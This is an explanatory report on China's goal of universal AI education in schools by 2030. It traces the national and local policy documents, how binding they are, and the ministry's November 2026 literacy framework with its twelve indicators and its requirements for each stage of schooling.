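# China's plan to make every schoolchild AI-literate by 2030

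## The 2030 goal and the schools it applies to

China's government wants every primary and secondary pupil in the country to be AI-literate by 2030. AI literacy means the values, knowledge, skills and habits of thought needed to understand artificial intelligence and use it sensibly. Since 2024 the Ministry of Education has encouraged schools to add AI courses, train teachers and run pilot programmes. In June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, included AI education at every stage of schooling in a five-year plan, according to The Star's *China pushes all school levels to teach AI in Xi's tech drive* (2026).

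Beijing wants AI literacy "to be universal among school children" by 2030, according to *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*, a Reuters article by Laurie Chen and Xiuyuan Ning published on 16 November 2026. The article doesn't name an official document that sets the goal. The Business Times (2026), a Singapore newspaper, ran it under the same title. Almost 200 million pupils attend the schools concerned. The reporters found a large but uneven effort, with little agreement on what AI literacy is, how to teach it or how to measure it.

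Ted Mo Chen of the education technology company ClassIn told Reuters that "implementation is all over the place." At Beijing New Talent Academy, a private boarding school that charges $39,000 a year, a 13-year-old has built more than 200 apps with AI, and classmates program humanoid robots to play football. At Funan County Qinqing High School in rural Anhui province, most of the 4,000 pupils are children of migrant workers. Pupils there learn core subjects from AI-generated lessons on tablets because the area is short of qualified teachers.

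### How Reuters worked

Over several weeks, the reporters visited schools, interviewed more than a dozen educators, parents and experts, and reviewed more than 100 academic papers and government procurement records. They also read provinces' published "AI+ education" plans. The ministry did not respond to their request for comment.

This kind of work is better at showing that something exists than how common it is. The firmest evidence is the binding plans that nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities have issued. Anyone can check a published plan, though it doesn't prove that schools are teaching the lessons. Procurement records show spending of at least $31 million in a year. Reuters thinks the true total is far higher because the money is spread across thousands of local budgets.

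The school visits are weaker evidence. China had 180,000 schools for the compulsory years alone in 2025, according to *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026), the Ministry of Education's annual statistical communiqué. A few visits cannot represent them, and the Beijing academy is especially unusual. Private schools teach about 6.5% of pupils in the compulsory years, and the government pays for nearly half of those places. The academy's fee is close to three times China's national income per head, which was $13,660 in 2024 according to WENR's *Country Overview*, a profile of the school system by the credential assessors World Education Services. Schools that let foreign reporters in are also likely to be the ones with something to show. The Anhui headmaster credited AI lessons with helping to raise university admissions from below 60% to 90% of pupils, but Reuters could not verify the figures.

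Still, a few contrasting cases are enough to show that an effort is uneven, so that part of the finding seems sound. The report doesn't establish how uneven it is, or whether most schools are closer to the Beijing academy or to a school with no AI lessons at all. The finding about disagreement over AI literacy became outdated sooner. On 30 November, two weeks after the report, the ministry published an AI literacy framework for pupils, which provides an official definition, though classroom practice will not have changed in that time.

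### From first grade to the gaokao

Children start primary school at about six and stay for six years. Three years of junior high school follow, and these nine years are compulsory and publicly funded. Senior high school is optional and lasts three years, at either a general (academic) or a vocational school. In a few places, primary school lasts five years.

| Stage | Grades | Usual ages | Pupils in 2025 |
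|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school | 1–6 | 6–11 | 101.8 million |
| Junior high school | 7–9 | 12–14 | 55.1 million |
| General senior high school | 10–12 | 15–17 | 30.4 million |
| Secondary vocational school | 10–12 | 15–17 | 11.2 million |

The pupil numbers come from the ministry's communiqué and exclude Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Reuters gave a figure of "almost 200 million" without a breakdown. Primary, junior high and general senior high schools together had 187.3 million pupils, and adding vocational schools brings the total to 198.5 million. The second total is much closer to the Reuters figure, which therefore probably includes about 11 million vocational pupils. Whether the 2030 goal covers them depends on the official texts.

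The total will also change before 2030. Education minister Huai Jinpeng said in an interview that primary enrolment peaked in 2023, and that he expected junior high enrolment to peak in 2026 and senior high enrolment in 2029 (Zou, 2025, *China's primary school population peaks, middle school to follow*). In 2025, 18.6 million children finished primary school but only 14.6 million started it. General senior high enrolment has just passed 30 million for the first time (China Education Daily (中国教育报), 2026, *“数”说中国基础教育*). A child who began first grade in autumn 2025 will be in sixth grade in autumn 2030, and everyone now in senior high school will have left.

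Pupils sit the first of two high-stakes examinations, the zhongkao, at the end of grade 9. *Education in China* (2016), the OECD's overview of the system, explains that admission to senior high school depends on the score and that the authorities use the results to assign pupils to particular schools. General schools prepare pupils for the second examination, for college entrance, while vocational schools concentrate on practical skills and internships, according to Yicai Global's *Academic High School Admissions Nearly Double to 61% in China Since 2001*.

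In 2025 about 17.2 million pupils finished junior high school. About 10.7 million entered general senior high schools, or roughly 62 for every 100 who finished, and another 3.7 million entered vocational schools. That leaves about a sixth unaccounted for, though some of these will have gone to technical schools under the labour authorities, which the ministry does not count. The chance of entering a general high school depends on where a family lives. In Shenzhen, the southern technology hub, Yicai Global reported a rate above 73%.

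Many parents and pupils regard vocational schools as inferior, and China Daily (2026) described the fear of ending up in one as a source of anxiety and intense competition. Some local governments are loosening the system. Xiangtan city and Jilin province are abolishing the fixed ratio between vocational and general places, and Shengsi, an island county in Zhejiang province, announced in January 2026 that it would end zhongkao selection.

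The second examination, the gaokao, comes at the end of grade 12, and with few exceptions universities admit undergraduates on their gaokao scores. In 2025, 13.35 million people registered for it, and 450,000 fewer did so in 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Fewer Students Are Taking China's College Entrance Exam* (2026). Colleges and universities took in 10.7 million new students in 2025, equal to about 80% of that year's registrations. By the ministry's count, only about 5.2 million of those places were on bachelor's courses, and the rest were at vocational colleges. Getting into a college has become normal, and much of the competition is over which one.

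Because so much depends on two sets of exam marks, a new subject that isn't examined has to compete for time with examined subjects. So it matters that two regions, Ningxia and Gansu, plan to add AI literacy to entrance examinations by 2027.

### Who decides and who carries it out

China's central, provincial and county governments share responsibility for its schools. Under Article 7 of the Compulsory Education Law (English text from the People's Government of Hunan Province), the State Council gives guidance, provincial governments make overall plans, and county governments play the main role in administration. The *Education Law of the People's Republic of China* (Beijing Municipal Government) divides responsibility similarly for schools up to the end of senior high. Local governments manage them under the State Council's leadership, while the Ministry of Education plans and coordinates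 nationally. In big cities, districts do what counties do elsewhere. Shanghai's rules (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025), for example, leave overall planning to the city and day-to-day administration to district governments. China has 2,895 counties and districts.

In practice, the ministry sends a policy document to the provinces. Each province writes its own version to suit local conditions and passes it to lower governments, which add practical instructions before it reaches schools. According to the OECD overview, central policies "aim to set general goals rather than dictate specific methods". Officials also tend to try a reform in a few cities or provinces first and extend it nationwide after studying the results. When a reform needs changes well beyond schools, the State Council announces it and sends it directly to local governments. The OECD account is ten years old, but the laws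 and the 2026 WENR profile describe the same division of labour.

The AI plan has followed this route. The ministry called for courses and pilots. Shanghai turned the general aim into at least 30 hours of AI teaching a year in every grade, and Beijing's city government decided to set up 100 demonstration schools. Some of the unevenness in the Reuters report is therefore to be expected in a Chinese school reform two years in, but local experiment does not explain all of it. The Anhui school turned to AI lessons because it could not find enough qualified teachers, and a county with that shortage starts well behind Shanghai, even though the national document applies to both.

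### Teaching about AI and teaching with AI

China's plan combines teaching pupils about AI with using AI to teach other subjects. Michigan Public (2026), an American public radio station, described a Chinese programme of the first kind, in which third graders learn the basics, fourth graders work on data and coding, and fifth graders study algorithms and "intelligent agents", programs that act on their own towards a goal. Xinhua's *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026) describes an example of the second kind at Beijing No. 13 Secondary School, where an AI agent reviews several weeks of each pupil's classroom participation, homework and quiz results before a mathematics lesson. The agent then produces sets of questions for pupils at different levels, which teachers check and revise before using them.

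A pupil can learn about AI and use it to learn other subjects in the same week. Xinhua's *China strives to cultivate tech-savvy generation in AI-driven classrooms* (2025) describes a 14-year-old boy in Shenzhen whose class was learning how a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, recognises handwritten digits by their shapes. He adjusted the network's settings himself, which is AI education. Earlier, he had used an AI "study buddy" to improve the flow of an essay, which is using AI to learn writing.

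The ministry has treated AI literacy and the use of AI in schools separately, at least on paper. In May 2025 it released a guideline on AI literacy and another on generative AI in schools, which Liang (2026), in *From primary to high schools, students showcase AI-powered projects*, called landmarks. News coverage often conflates the two. The Reuters report mentions almost 200 million pupils in the same sentence as "one of the world's largest AI-assisted learning experiments", but that figure is total enrolment, and nobody has counted how many of those children learn from AI systems. Stan (2026), in *China's AI education push*, went further and wrote that nearly half of the provinces have binding plans to make every schoolchild AI-literate. The plans that Reuters reviewed cover lessons about AI, but also health monitoring in Beijing and facial recognition in Guizhou's classrooms, which don't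 teach children about AI.

The difference matters for judging the 2030 goal, because a pupil could learn three years of mathematics from a tablet without knowing how the system chose the questions. Pupils could also come to understand neural networks quite well from a teacher with a blackboard. So if admissions at the Anhui school really did rise to 90%, that would be evidence about how well AI teaches school subjects, but it wouldn't show whether the pupils had become AI-literate.

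Generative AI systems produce text, images, computer code or other content on request. They learn patterns from very large collections of existing material and use them to compose something new, which can be fluent but wrong. The most familiar form is the chatbot, which writes replies to the questions or instructions a user types. The best-known Chinese chatbots include Doubao, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, and DeepSeek, from the company of the same name. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026), a South China Morning Post article about pupils' homework, also mentions Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's Ernie Bot and ChatGLM.

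Pupils can use these chatbots at home, where no teacher chooses the task or checks the answer. Peng Gaodi, the 13-year-old app builder at the Beijing academy, told Reuters that getting stuck on a problem at home used to mean calling a teacher: "But now I can just ask AI to help me learn better."

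## How the goal was set and whom it binds

The 2030 deadline comes from the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools*, a notice dated 18 November 2024. The ministry told provincial education departments to "basically universalize" AI education in primary and secondary schools by 2030, which is a goal for what schools offer. Later national plans also aim to raise pupils' AI literacy, but none commits the government to bringing every pupil up to a standard by a given date.

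### How AI lessons became national policy

AI lessons began as a minor item in a plan about technology and industry. Near the end of its 2017 national plan for AI development, the State Council called for AI-related courses and more programming in primary and secondary schools. In the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, this call appears in a passage on popular science, alongside competitions and exhibition halls. The State Council gave schools no deadline and put the Ministry of Science and Technology, which doesn't run schools, in charge of moving the plan forward.

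The Ministry of Education took up the idea in 2019 in a directive on the "information literacy" of teachers and students, meaning their ability to find and use information. The ministry planned to push for AI courses and spread programming in steps, according to Xinhua's *China to push for AI courses to be offered at primary, secondary schools* (2019).

Some cities then moved faster than the ministry. In July 2023, the Shenzhen Municipal Education Bureau issued its *Work Plan for Promoting Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024), which promised an AI curriculum and better-trained teachers by 2025. Shanghai's education commission followed in September 2024 with *上海市推进实施人工智能赋能基础教育高质量发展的行动方案（2024-2026年）* (2024), an action plan based partly on the 2017 document. So the ministry was partly catching up when it issued its notice that November. *AI education in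 elementary and secondary schools by 2030* (2024), by the research firm China Policy, called the notice the first national document on the topic. That seems fair, since the 2019 directive dealt with information literacy more broadly.

The notice added a deadline and a list of duties. Local governments had to spend more on AI education, plan teacher training and give extra support to rural schools. Their education departments had to set up "leading groups" to run the work and had to assess schools on it regularly.

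Two months later, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, which together far outrank a ministry office, set out their aims for the whole education system up to 2035. Their *Plan for the Construction of China into an Education Powerhouse* (2025) did little to define the AI goal. Its milestones are 2027 and 2035, so the 2030 date doesn't come from there. Its item on AI calls for digital literacy standards for teachers and students. The ministry's newspaper, China Education Daily (中国教育报), has since cited that item as one of the grounds for the literacy framework of November 2026.

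In August 2025 the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which covers the whole economy. Its paragraph on training talent calls for AI education at all academic levels. The document also sets adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but these don't refer to pupils, and the school goal has no comparable figures.

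### The Action Plan of April 2026

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) is much broader than the 2024 notice. The ministry issued it jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission (China's main economic planning agency), the ministries responsible for industry and for science, and the National Data Administration. Caixin's *China Unveils National 'AI+Education' Plan to Transform Classrooms by 2030* (2026) described a strategy that ranges from personalised tutoring to predicting demographic shifts.

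Only the first of the plan's sixteen measures is mainly about teaching schoolchildren how AI works. The next four extend AI education to universities, vocational courses, the general public and teachers, whose qualification exams will include AI. Another four are about using AI. Pupils would get "intelligent learning companions" and digital records of their progress, teachers would get help with preparing lessons and marking, officials would use AI to forecast school populations and set exams, and researchers would use it in laboratories. The remaining seven deal with computing power, AI models built for education, shared applications, new kinds of classroom, research, funding and standards, international cooperation, and security. Under security, the five bodies listed fraud, leaks of private information and exam-oriented "rat races" among the problems to prevent.

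In its 2024 notice, the ministry encouraged local authorities to include AI in school curricula. Under the plan's first measure, it now wants "full inclusion". Schools should offer AI courses "fully, in sufficient quantity, and with high quality", and schools in remote areas should get help using national online platforms for them. The plan, which has the backing of five national bodies, does not set a national number of lessons. Local authorities are to write curriculum guidelines that set the objectives, content and class hours for each stage of schooling, so the minimum class hours for a pupil depend on the province or city.

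In June 2026 the State Council endorsed the "AI + Education" programme in *教育发展"十五五"规划* (2026), the education plan for 2026–2030. The plan's only sentence on AI lessons calls for advancing AI education at every stage of schooling, raising students' AI literacy, and strengthening their ability to pose and solve problems. Xinhua's *China pledges to build strong educational system in 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026) summarised the plan's overall aim for 2030 as a high-quality education system that is essentially complete. The plan's paragraph on 2030 doesn't mention AI.

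### Lessons for everyone or literacy for everyone

The six national documents differ in what they ask for and in whether they attach a date to it.

| Document | Issued | Aim for schools and pupils | Date attached to that aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development plan | 2017 | "set up AI-related courses" | None |
| 2024 notice | November 2024 | "basically universalize AI education in primary and secondary schools" | 2030 |
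| Education plan for 2024–2035 | January 2025 | "digital literacy standards for teachers and students" | None of its own |
| "AI+" opinions | August 2025 | "Promote AI education at all academic levels" | None |
| Action Plan | April 2026 | "an AI education system covering all stages of schooling" and "a long-term mechanism for cultivating AI literacy among all people" | 2030 |
| Education plan for 2026–2030 | June 2026 | AI education at every stage, and higher AI literacy among students | None of its own |

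Both dated aims concern the provision of AI education. Nearly all schools should be teaching about AI by 2030 under the 2024 notice, and a system and a mechanism should exist by then under the Action Plan. A government can build a mechanism for cultivating literacy while many children remain far from literate.

"Basically" weakens the aim further. The ministry set no percentage, so it could declare success at 85% of schools or at 98%. The word is also easy to misplace in English. China Policy wrote that the ministry wanted to "cover basic AI education", which makes the lessons sound elementary, whereas in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), "basically" describes how many schools the policy reaches.

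Chinese plans do sometimes set outcomes for individual pupils. In the same education plan for 2026–2030, the State Council wants every student to master at least one sport, which is a result, and to get at least two hours of physical activity a day, which is a provision. Both are fairly easy to check. The sentence on AI comes shortly afterwards and includes neither kind of target.

The claim that every pupil will be AI-literate probably grew out of small changes in wording. In May 2025, China Daily (2025) reported a pledge to "universalize AI education", which matches the notice except that it omits "basically". By April 2026, China Daily's *China aims to build an AI literacy system* (2026) was quoting Zhou Dawang, who heads the ministry's department of science, technology and informatisation, on a "general AI literacy system" for all stages of education. The Chinese text of the Action Plan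 uses 通识教育 ("general education") here. Xinhua's *China moves to bring AI into classrooms as it accelerates digital push* (2026) was closer to the original, with "a comprehensive AI education system". Reuters then wrote in November that Beijing wanted AI literacy to be universal, and Stan's headline that day had "every schoolchild AI-literate by 2030". It is unknown whether the Reuters reporters worked from China Daily's wording.

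Reuters's version, "universal AI literacy", is a loose but defensible description of what the government hopes for. Raising pupils' AI literacy is official policy, and the Action Plan's mechanism is meant for "all people". None of the six documents supports Stan's headline, which describes a result for each child.

There was also no national standard for children to meet. The ministry's literacy framework is dated 17 November 2026, the day after the Reuters report. An official in the ministry's basic education department told China Education Daily that schools needed the framework because local AI teaching had suffered from unclear literacy goals and requirements for each stage. Provinces had therefore spent two of the six years between the notice and the deadline working towards a goal whose content the ministry itself considered vague.

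The aim of near-universal AI lessons doesn't clearly extend to vocational pupils. The 2024 notice applies to 中小学, "primary and secondary schools", a term that normally leaves out vocational schools. Shanghai's education commission had to add "including secondary vocational schools" in brackets to cover them in its plan. The Action Plan's wider system covers all stages of schooling and includes vocational education.

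### What "binding" means

The Reuters report *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* counts "binding plans" in nearly half of provinces and municipalities but doesn't define the term. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments, so the figure must be about 14 or 15. Earlier, in April 2026, a ministry spokesperson said eleven regions, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, were already acting, according to Global Neighbours' *China unveils national AI education plan to transform classrooms by 2030*. The two counts may use different criteria, so they don't prove that the number rose.

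These plans are instructions from a higher authority to a lower one, not laws, and they usually come with a short cover letter that contains the actual order. The Action Plan's cover notice instructs recipients to implement the plan conscientiously. Shanghai's is addressed to district education bureaus and other city bodies, which must carry out the plan in light of their own circumstances. The plans therefore bind officials and, through them, head teachers. They don't give children a right to AI lessons, and the national documents contain nothing a parent could enforce if a school offered none.

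English translations can make the duties look stricter than they are. CSET's translators use "must" throughout the 2024 notice and "shall" throughout the Action Plan, but Chinese policy documents, including the June 2026 plan, usually list tasks as plain verbs such as "advance" or "improve". Readers can better judge how strict a task is by whether it comes with a number or only with encouragement. Beijing told its schools to provide at least eight class hours a year, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to introduce AI courses across primary, secondary schools* (2025), which an inspector could check against a timetable. Shanghai's 2024 plan aims overall to "encourage and support" schools in trying out AI teaching, although the city now also has a minimum.

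Gansu, a north-western province, will teach AI through existing subjects such as science, information technology and labour education, and will develop 30 schools as provincial bases, according to *甘肃着力推进中小学人工智能教育* (Zeng, 2026). The number of base schools is easy to verify, but it is much harder to establish whether every other school has added AI to its science lessons.

The 2024 notice, the Action Plan and the June 2026 plan set no penalty for a locality that falls short. The pressure comes from assessment and from superiors. The education plan for 2024–2035 gives Party committees and governments at every level "political responsibility" for carrying it out, and strengthens school inspectorates at national, provincial, city and county level. The Ministry of Education must monitor progress under the 2026–2030 plan. With the new literacy framework, the ministry also wants inspection bodies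 to take part in the work on AI education. The Australian Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools (Year 1-12)* (2025) reports that Xi Jinping called AI education fundamental to education reform at a Politburo meeting in April 2025, so officials know that the subject matters to the leadership. An official who ignored the notice would be taking a career risk, though probably a smaller one than letting exam results slip.

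This arrangement has two weak points. Under the 2024 notice, the local education departments that must provide AI education also assess whether schools are teaching it, so they have a reason to assess generously. Schools can also fold AI into other subjects, so they can report full coverage after changing very little. Compulsory education in general has a tougher procedure, in which inspectors certify counties for providing it evenly and to a good standard. The national plans set up no such certification for AI lessons. The ministry announced on 30 November that AI literacy would enter education quality assessment, and Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026) reported that local authorities would have to monitor it regularly. That could partly address these weaknesses, depending on what the authorities measure.

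### Pilots and model schools

The ministry relies on examples as much as on orders. Before the Action Plan, it ran a 2025 pilot programme in 17 provinces and municipalities and 18 universities, according to Global Neighbours. Chen (2026), in *教育部:智能科学与技术一级学科硕博士授权点已近2000个*, reported a consistent figure of more than 30 provinces, cities and universities from the ministry's press conference on 10 April. The pilots cover the use of AI in education generally, so a province's participation is little indication of how many of its children have AI lessons.

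The ministry has named model schools as "AI education bases", which are supposed to produce courses and materials that other schools can copy. By early 2026 there were more than 500 of them (Wen and Zhang, 2026, *教什么?怎么教?"人工智能+教育"系统推进*), or fewer than three for every thousand schools in the compulsory years. The notice also created a separate AI category in the awards for teaching achievements, which gives ambitious schools another reason to take part. These measures do little for a school that has no suitable teacher and no prospect of an award.

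Chinese officials and researchers are aware of the problem. In January 2026 Shandong's provincial education research institute reviewed the new policies in its bulletin, *教育改革资讯* (2026), and wrote that AI education should turn from a "bonsai" into a "landscape". "Bonsai" is a common Chinese jibe at showcase projects that never spread.

### From the national notice to Guangdong's schools

In Guangdong, for example, the southern province that includes Guangzhou and Shenzhen, national orders passed through the province to the city. The provincial education department issued an action plan for AI in basic education for 2024–2027. Guangzhou's education bureau (广州市教育局) then wrote its own measures, *关于深化广州市中小学人工智能与教育融合创新的若干措施（2025-2027年）*. Their opening sentence cites the national education plan, the ministry's 2024 notice and the provincial action plan as the documents the city is carrying out.

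Guangzhou turned the ministry's general aim into a minimum for each grade. From third to eighth grade, the minimum is one class hour every two weeks. Schools find the time within existing subjects, including information technology, science and labour education. The city also encourages schools that can to add an AI activity after school or off campus each term. Senior high schools must organise at least one project a term in which pupils use AI across subjects. For vocational schools, the city has only committed to "explore" a general AI course.

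The minimum for younger pupils stops at eighth grade, and the senior high requirement covers only grades 10 and 11. That leaves out grades 9 and 12, when pupils sit the zhongkao and gaokao entrance examinations. The bureau gives no reason, but the pattern suggests that even a city with firm rules on AI lessons puts exam preparation first. "Universal" in Guangzhou therefore means that all pupils get AI lessons at some point in their schooling, not every year.

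Guangdong has since added a "2+1" scheme: a literacy framework for teachers, another for pupils, and a curriculum guideline. China Education Daily cited the scheme as a model on 1 December, when it explained the national framework. The province supplied the goals and course outlines that the ministry's official had found missing elsewhere.

The Shenzhen class in which a 14-year-old adjusted a neural network may owe more to the city's early start and its technology companies than to the ministry's national notice. China Daily described such lessons as becoming a required course in some schools in May 2025, half a year after the notice, but Shenzhen's own plan was by then almost two years old. Cities like this would probably have taught AI without a national goal, so the notice matters more in places that had no plans of their own.

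Many of the local plans will expire before the 2030 deadline. Shanghai's 2024 plan ends at the close of 2026, and Guangdong's and Guangzhou's end in 2027, while Gansu's runs to 2030.

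## What China means by AI literacy

The Ministry of Education defines an AI-literate pupil as one who stays in charge when working with AI. The ministry calls this "human leadership in human-AI collaboration" (人机协同中的人类主导) and made it the core idea of its literacy framework. Its social media account, 微言教育, published the framework on 30 November in *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》* (2026), along with an order for provincial education departments to base their AI courses, staffing and assessment on it.

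The framework divides AI literacy into values, knowledge, skills and thinking, and then into twelve indicators. Tang and Liu (2026) listed the indicators in *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》*, an article in the newspaper Guangming Daily.

| Dimension | Indicator | What pupils should learn to do |
|---|---|---|
| Values | People first | Put human dignity, development and choice first, and leave final decisions to people |
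| Values | Sustainable development | Consider AI's effects on fairness, the environment and later generations |
| Knowledge | Basic principles of AI | Understand what AI is, how it works and where its abilities end |
| Knowledge | AI and the development of society | Recognise the opportunities and problems AI brings to their own lives and to society |
| Skills | Defining and breaking down a problem | Turn a real problem into tasks and decide which of them AI should help with |
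| Skills | Interacting with AI and guiding it | Explain a task clearly and get better results out of the system |
| Skills | Examining and evaluating content | Judge whether an answer is true, reasonable and suitable, and correct it |
| Skills | Reflecting and improving | Look back at the goal, the choice of tool, the way they used it and the result |
| Thinking | Computational thinking | Set out a problem in steps that a computer could work through |
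| Thinking | Systems thinking | See how the parts of a situation affect one another |
| Thinking | Critical thinking | Question claims and weigh the evidence for them |
| Thinking | Innovative thinking | Come up with new ideas and develop them |

The descriptions of the four kinds of thinking use the terms' ordinary meanings. In its public explanation, the ministry describes them together as the ability to analyse AI's effects from several angles and spot ethical and safety risks.

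Only one of the twelve indicators is mainly about how the technology works, and none is about programming. That is a change from 2017 and 2019, when national documents mentioned AI courses and programming together. Tang and Liu wrote that even a pupil who can operate several AI tools and ask fluent questions does not meet the ministry's definition.

Some of the indicators overlap. A pupil who doubts a chatbot's answer and checks it is evaluating content, thinking critically and putting people first, since the last of these indicators includes judging AI's suggestions carefully. The overlap does no harm in lessons, but it will make the indicators hard to score separately.

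### Who decides, and on what grounds

Human leadership mostly concerns decisions. In *教育部基础教育司负责人就《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》答记者问* (Jiao, 2026), an official in the ministry's basic education department said that pupils should be clear about which work is theirs and which is AI's, and should not hand over key judgements or final decisions. The official wanted pupils neither to believe that technology can do everything nor to fear it.

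A rule that pupils should stay in charge doesn't tell them when to trust AI. For that, the ministry says pupils should test what AI produces against what they have learned, factual evidence and "value criteria". What they have learned matters most in practice. Chatbots often cover a subject in far more depth than a 12-year-old has studied it, and a pupil who knows little history has few ways of noticing a mistake about the Tang dynasty. AI literacy in this sense therefore depends heavily on lessons in other subjects, and a school could not teach it in an AI class alone.

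"Value criteria" is harder to interpret because the official did not say whose values pupils should apply, or what they should do with an accurate answer that conflicts with those values.

### From primary school to senior high

Each indicator has separate descriptions for primary, junior high and senior high school, 36 in all. Primary schools should focus on experience and first impressions of AI, junior high schools on understanding AI and using it responsibly, and senior high schools on complex tasks, systematic evaluation and innovation.

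Cover News (2026), in *教育部：引导小学生使用人工智能时不盲目听从或依赖其结果*, reported the requirements for putting people first and for basic principles in detail.

| Stage | People first | Basic principles of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Primary (grades 1–6) | Understand that AI can help with study and daily life but can't replace a person's thinking, judgement and choices. Don't blindly follow or rely on its results. Begin to use it safely and appropriately. | Know common forms such as speech recognition, image classification and content generation. Know that AI has to learn from data. Get a first idea of its strengths, weaknesses and limits in activities guided by a teacher. |
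| Junior high (grades 7–9) | Understand that people should lead. Judge AI's suggestions carefully. Recognise that AI should serve people's real needs. Respect other people's privacy, dignity and intellectual property. | Know how AI completes a task, from collecting data and training a model to producing and evaluating results. Understand core ideas such as supervised learning. Begin to see how data, algorithms and performance are related. Know that collecting data raises privacy issues. |
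| Senior high (grades 10–12) | Understand that people should make the final decisions on key matters and answer for them. Consider how AI affects human dignity, rights and development. Weigh ethical risks and safety limits. | Understand how generative AI and other advanced forms work. Understand how data, algorithms, models, outputs and evaluation are related. Recognise AI's built-in limitations and potential risks. |

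Supervised learning, the main technical idea for junior high, means training a program on examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as thousands of photographs marked "cat" or "dog". It is a sensible place to start because a class can try it with a few dozen pictures and watch the program improve.

A drawback of this order is that pupils don't learn how generative AI works until senior high. Primary pupils learn that AI can generate content and that it has limits, but a 13-year-old could meet the requirement on basic principles without knowing why a chatbot makes things up, which is probably the most useful thing for a chatbot user to know. Most children will have used chatbots for years by the time they reach senior high. In a 2025 survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center, which Tang and Liu cite, more than 60% of some 8,500 primary and secondary pupils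 had already used AI.

Many pupils may never reach the stage that covers how generative AI works. The ministry's order doesn't mention vocational schools, so a teenager who enters one at 15 may have no national requirement to learn this.

### Checking one answer at three ages

The requirements build on one another, as an invented example shows. A class is preparing a project on its town's river. One pupil asks a chatbot whether the water has become cleaner, and it replies that pollution has fallen by 40% in ten years. Under the indicator on evaluating content, the pupil should judge whether the figure is true, reasonable and suited to the purpose. How far a pupil can take these judgements depends on age.

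A fourth grader should know that the chatbot learned from data and can be wrong. It would be enough for the pupil to check the figure with the teacher or a second source before copying it onto the poster. The pupil needn't be able to explain what might have gone wrong.

By eighth grade, the pupil knows that a model's performance depends on its training data, and can ask how much the chatbot would have learned about a small town's river. The chatbot's figure might come from a bigger river or from the whole country. The pupil could check it against the local environment bureau's measurements. The class must also respect intellectual property if it wants to use the chatbot's text or someone's photographs.

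An eleventh-grader should understand that a generative system composes likely-sounding text, so a precise number in its answer isn't evidence that anyone measured it. The pupil might also notice that "pollution" could refer to several substances, and that a fall in one is weak evidence that the river is safe to swim in. If the class then uses the claim in a letter asking the town government to open a bathing spot, the senior high requirement on responsibility would make the pupils answerable for it, even though it came from an AI.

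All three pupils are doing the same thing, each with more knowledge than the last. China Education Daily quoted Xiong Zhang, a professor at Beihang University in Beijing, who called this kind of progression a "spiral" and contrasted it with the disconnected stages of earlier AI teaching. But the primary description covers all six years of primary school, so it is the same for a six-year-old who can barely read the chatbot's reply and an 11-year-old about to start junior high. Teachers will have to work out the steps in between.

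### What the framework settles

Reuters correctly reported on 16 November that China had no standard framework for measuring AI literacy. The ministry's framework is dated the next day, almost certainly by coincidence, since its 36 stage descriptions would have taken more than a day to write.

The official Jiao interviewed gave two reasons for the framework besides the vagueness of local goals. First, the ministry was carrying out the leadership's plans, including Xi Jinping's call for AI education at every stage of schooling. Second, other countries had begun adding AI literacy to basic education, so China wanted its own version, one that would also raise its influence abroad. Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework for primary and secondary students* (2026) translated this last aim as contributing "Chinese approaches to global AI education".

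A common definition was needed because Chinese researchers and industry bodies had been producing their own, including three in the first half of 2026. Wang Ying, Li Zhixun, Wang Qiong and colleagues (2026), in *中小学生人工智能素养*, proposed a "3×3 framework" of cognition, thinking and ethics, each at a low, intermediate and high level. They based it on Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning goals from simple recall up to creating something new, and argued that schools should train "co-creators" instead of mere users of AI. Mu, Xie and Hu (2026), in *中小学如何开好人工智能课程*, listed its components as sound ideas about people and AI, technical principles, methods of use, "intelligent thinking" and social responsibility. The China Software Industry Association (2026), in *青少年人工智能应用创新能力测评标准*, issued a standard for assessing how well adolescents apply AI and innovate with it.

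These definitions have much in common. Both academic versions include some understanding of AI, a way of thinking and a sense of responsibility. The definitions differ on what else to include and how much weight to give it. Wang Ying and colleagues have no separate dimension for practical skills, whereas four of the ministry's twelve indicators cover skills, all of them in working with an AI system. The software association, whose members sell software, chose to assess application and innovation. A pupil could do well by one definition and poorly by another, and two provinces using different ones could not have compared their results.

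The ministry's version has an authority that the others lack, because provinces must base courses and teaching materials on it. The ministry also describes it as a blueprint for teacher training. Cai Ke, a professor at Minzu University of China, told China Education Daily that it turns literacy from an idea into a public standard that schools can describe, divide into stages and assess. The words "2026 edition" in the title imply that it will be revised, and the ministry says it will keep updating the definition and the requirements for each stage. That seems wise, because a list of "advanced forms" of AI goes out of date within a year or two.

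The requirements use verbs such as "know", "understand" and "begin to see", which give little guidance on how to assess pupils. Two teachers could reasonably disagree about whether the same pupil had met the junior high requirement on supervised learning. One might accept a memorized definition, while the other might want the pupil to train a small model and explain its mistakes. The ministry has left it to provinces to monitor pupils' literacy, so they will have to decide what counts as evidence.

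More importantly, the ministry's order to the provinces does not include the 2030 deadline, a set number of lessons, or the share of pupils who should meet the requirements. The deadline therefore still applies to the lessons and not to what pupils learn from them.

The ministry also didn't say what should happen to existing definitions, such as the one in Guangdong's framework for pupils. Under the order, provinces are to follow the national framework in light of local conditions, which could mean rewriting the provincial framework or just checking that it doesn't conflict with the national one.

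### The OECD and UNESCO versions

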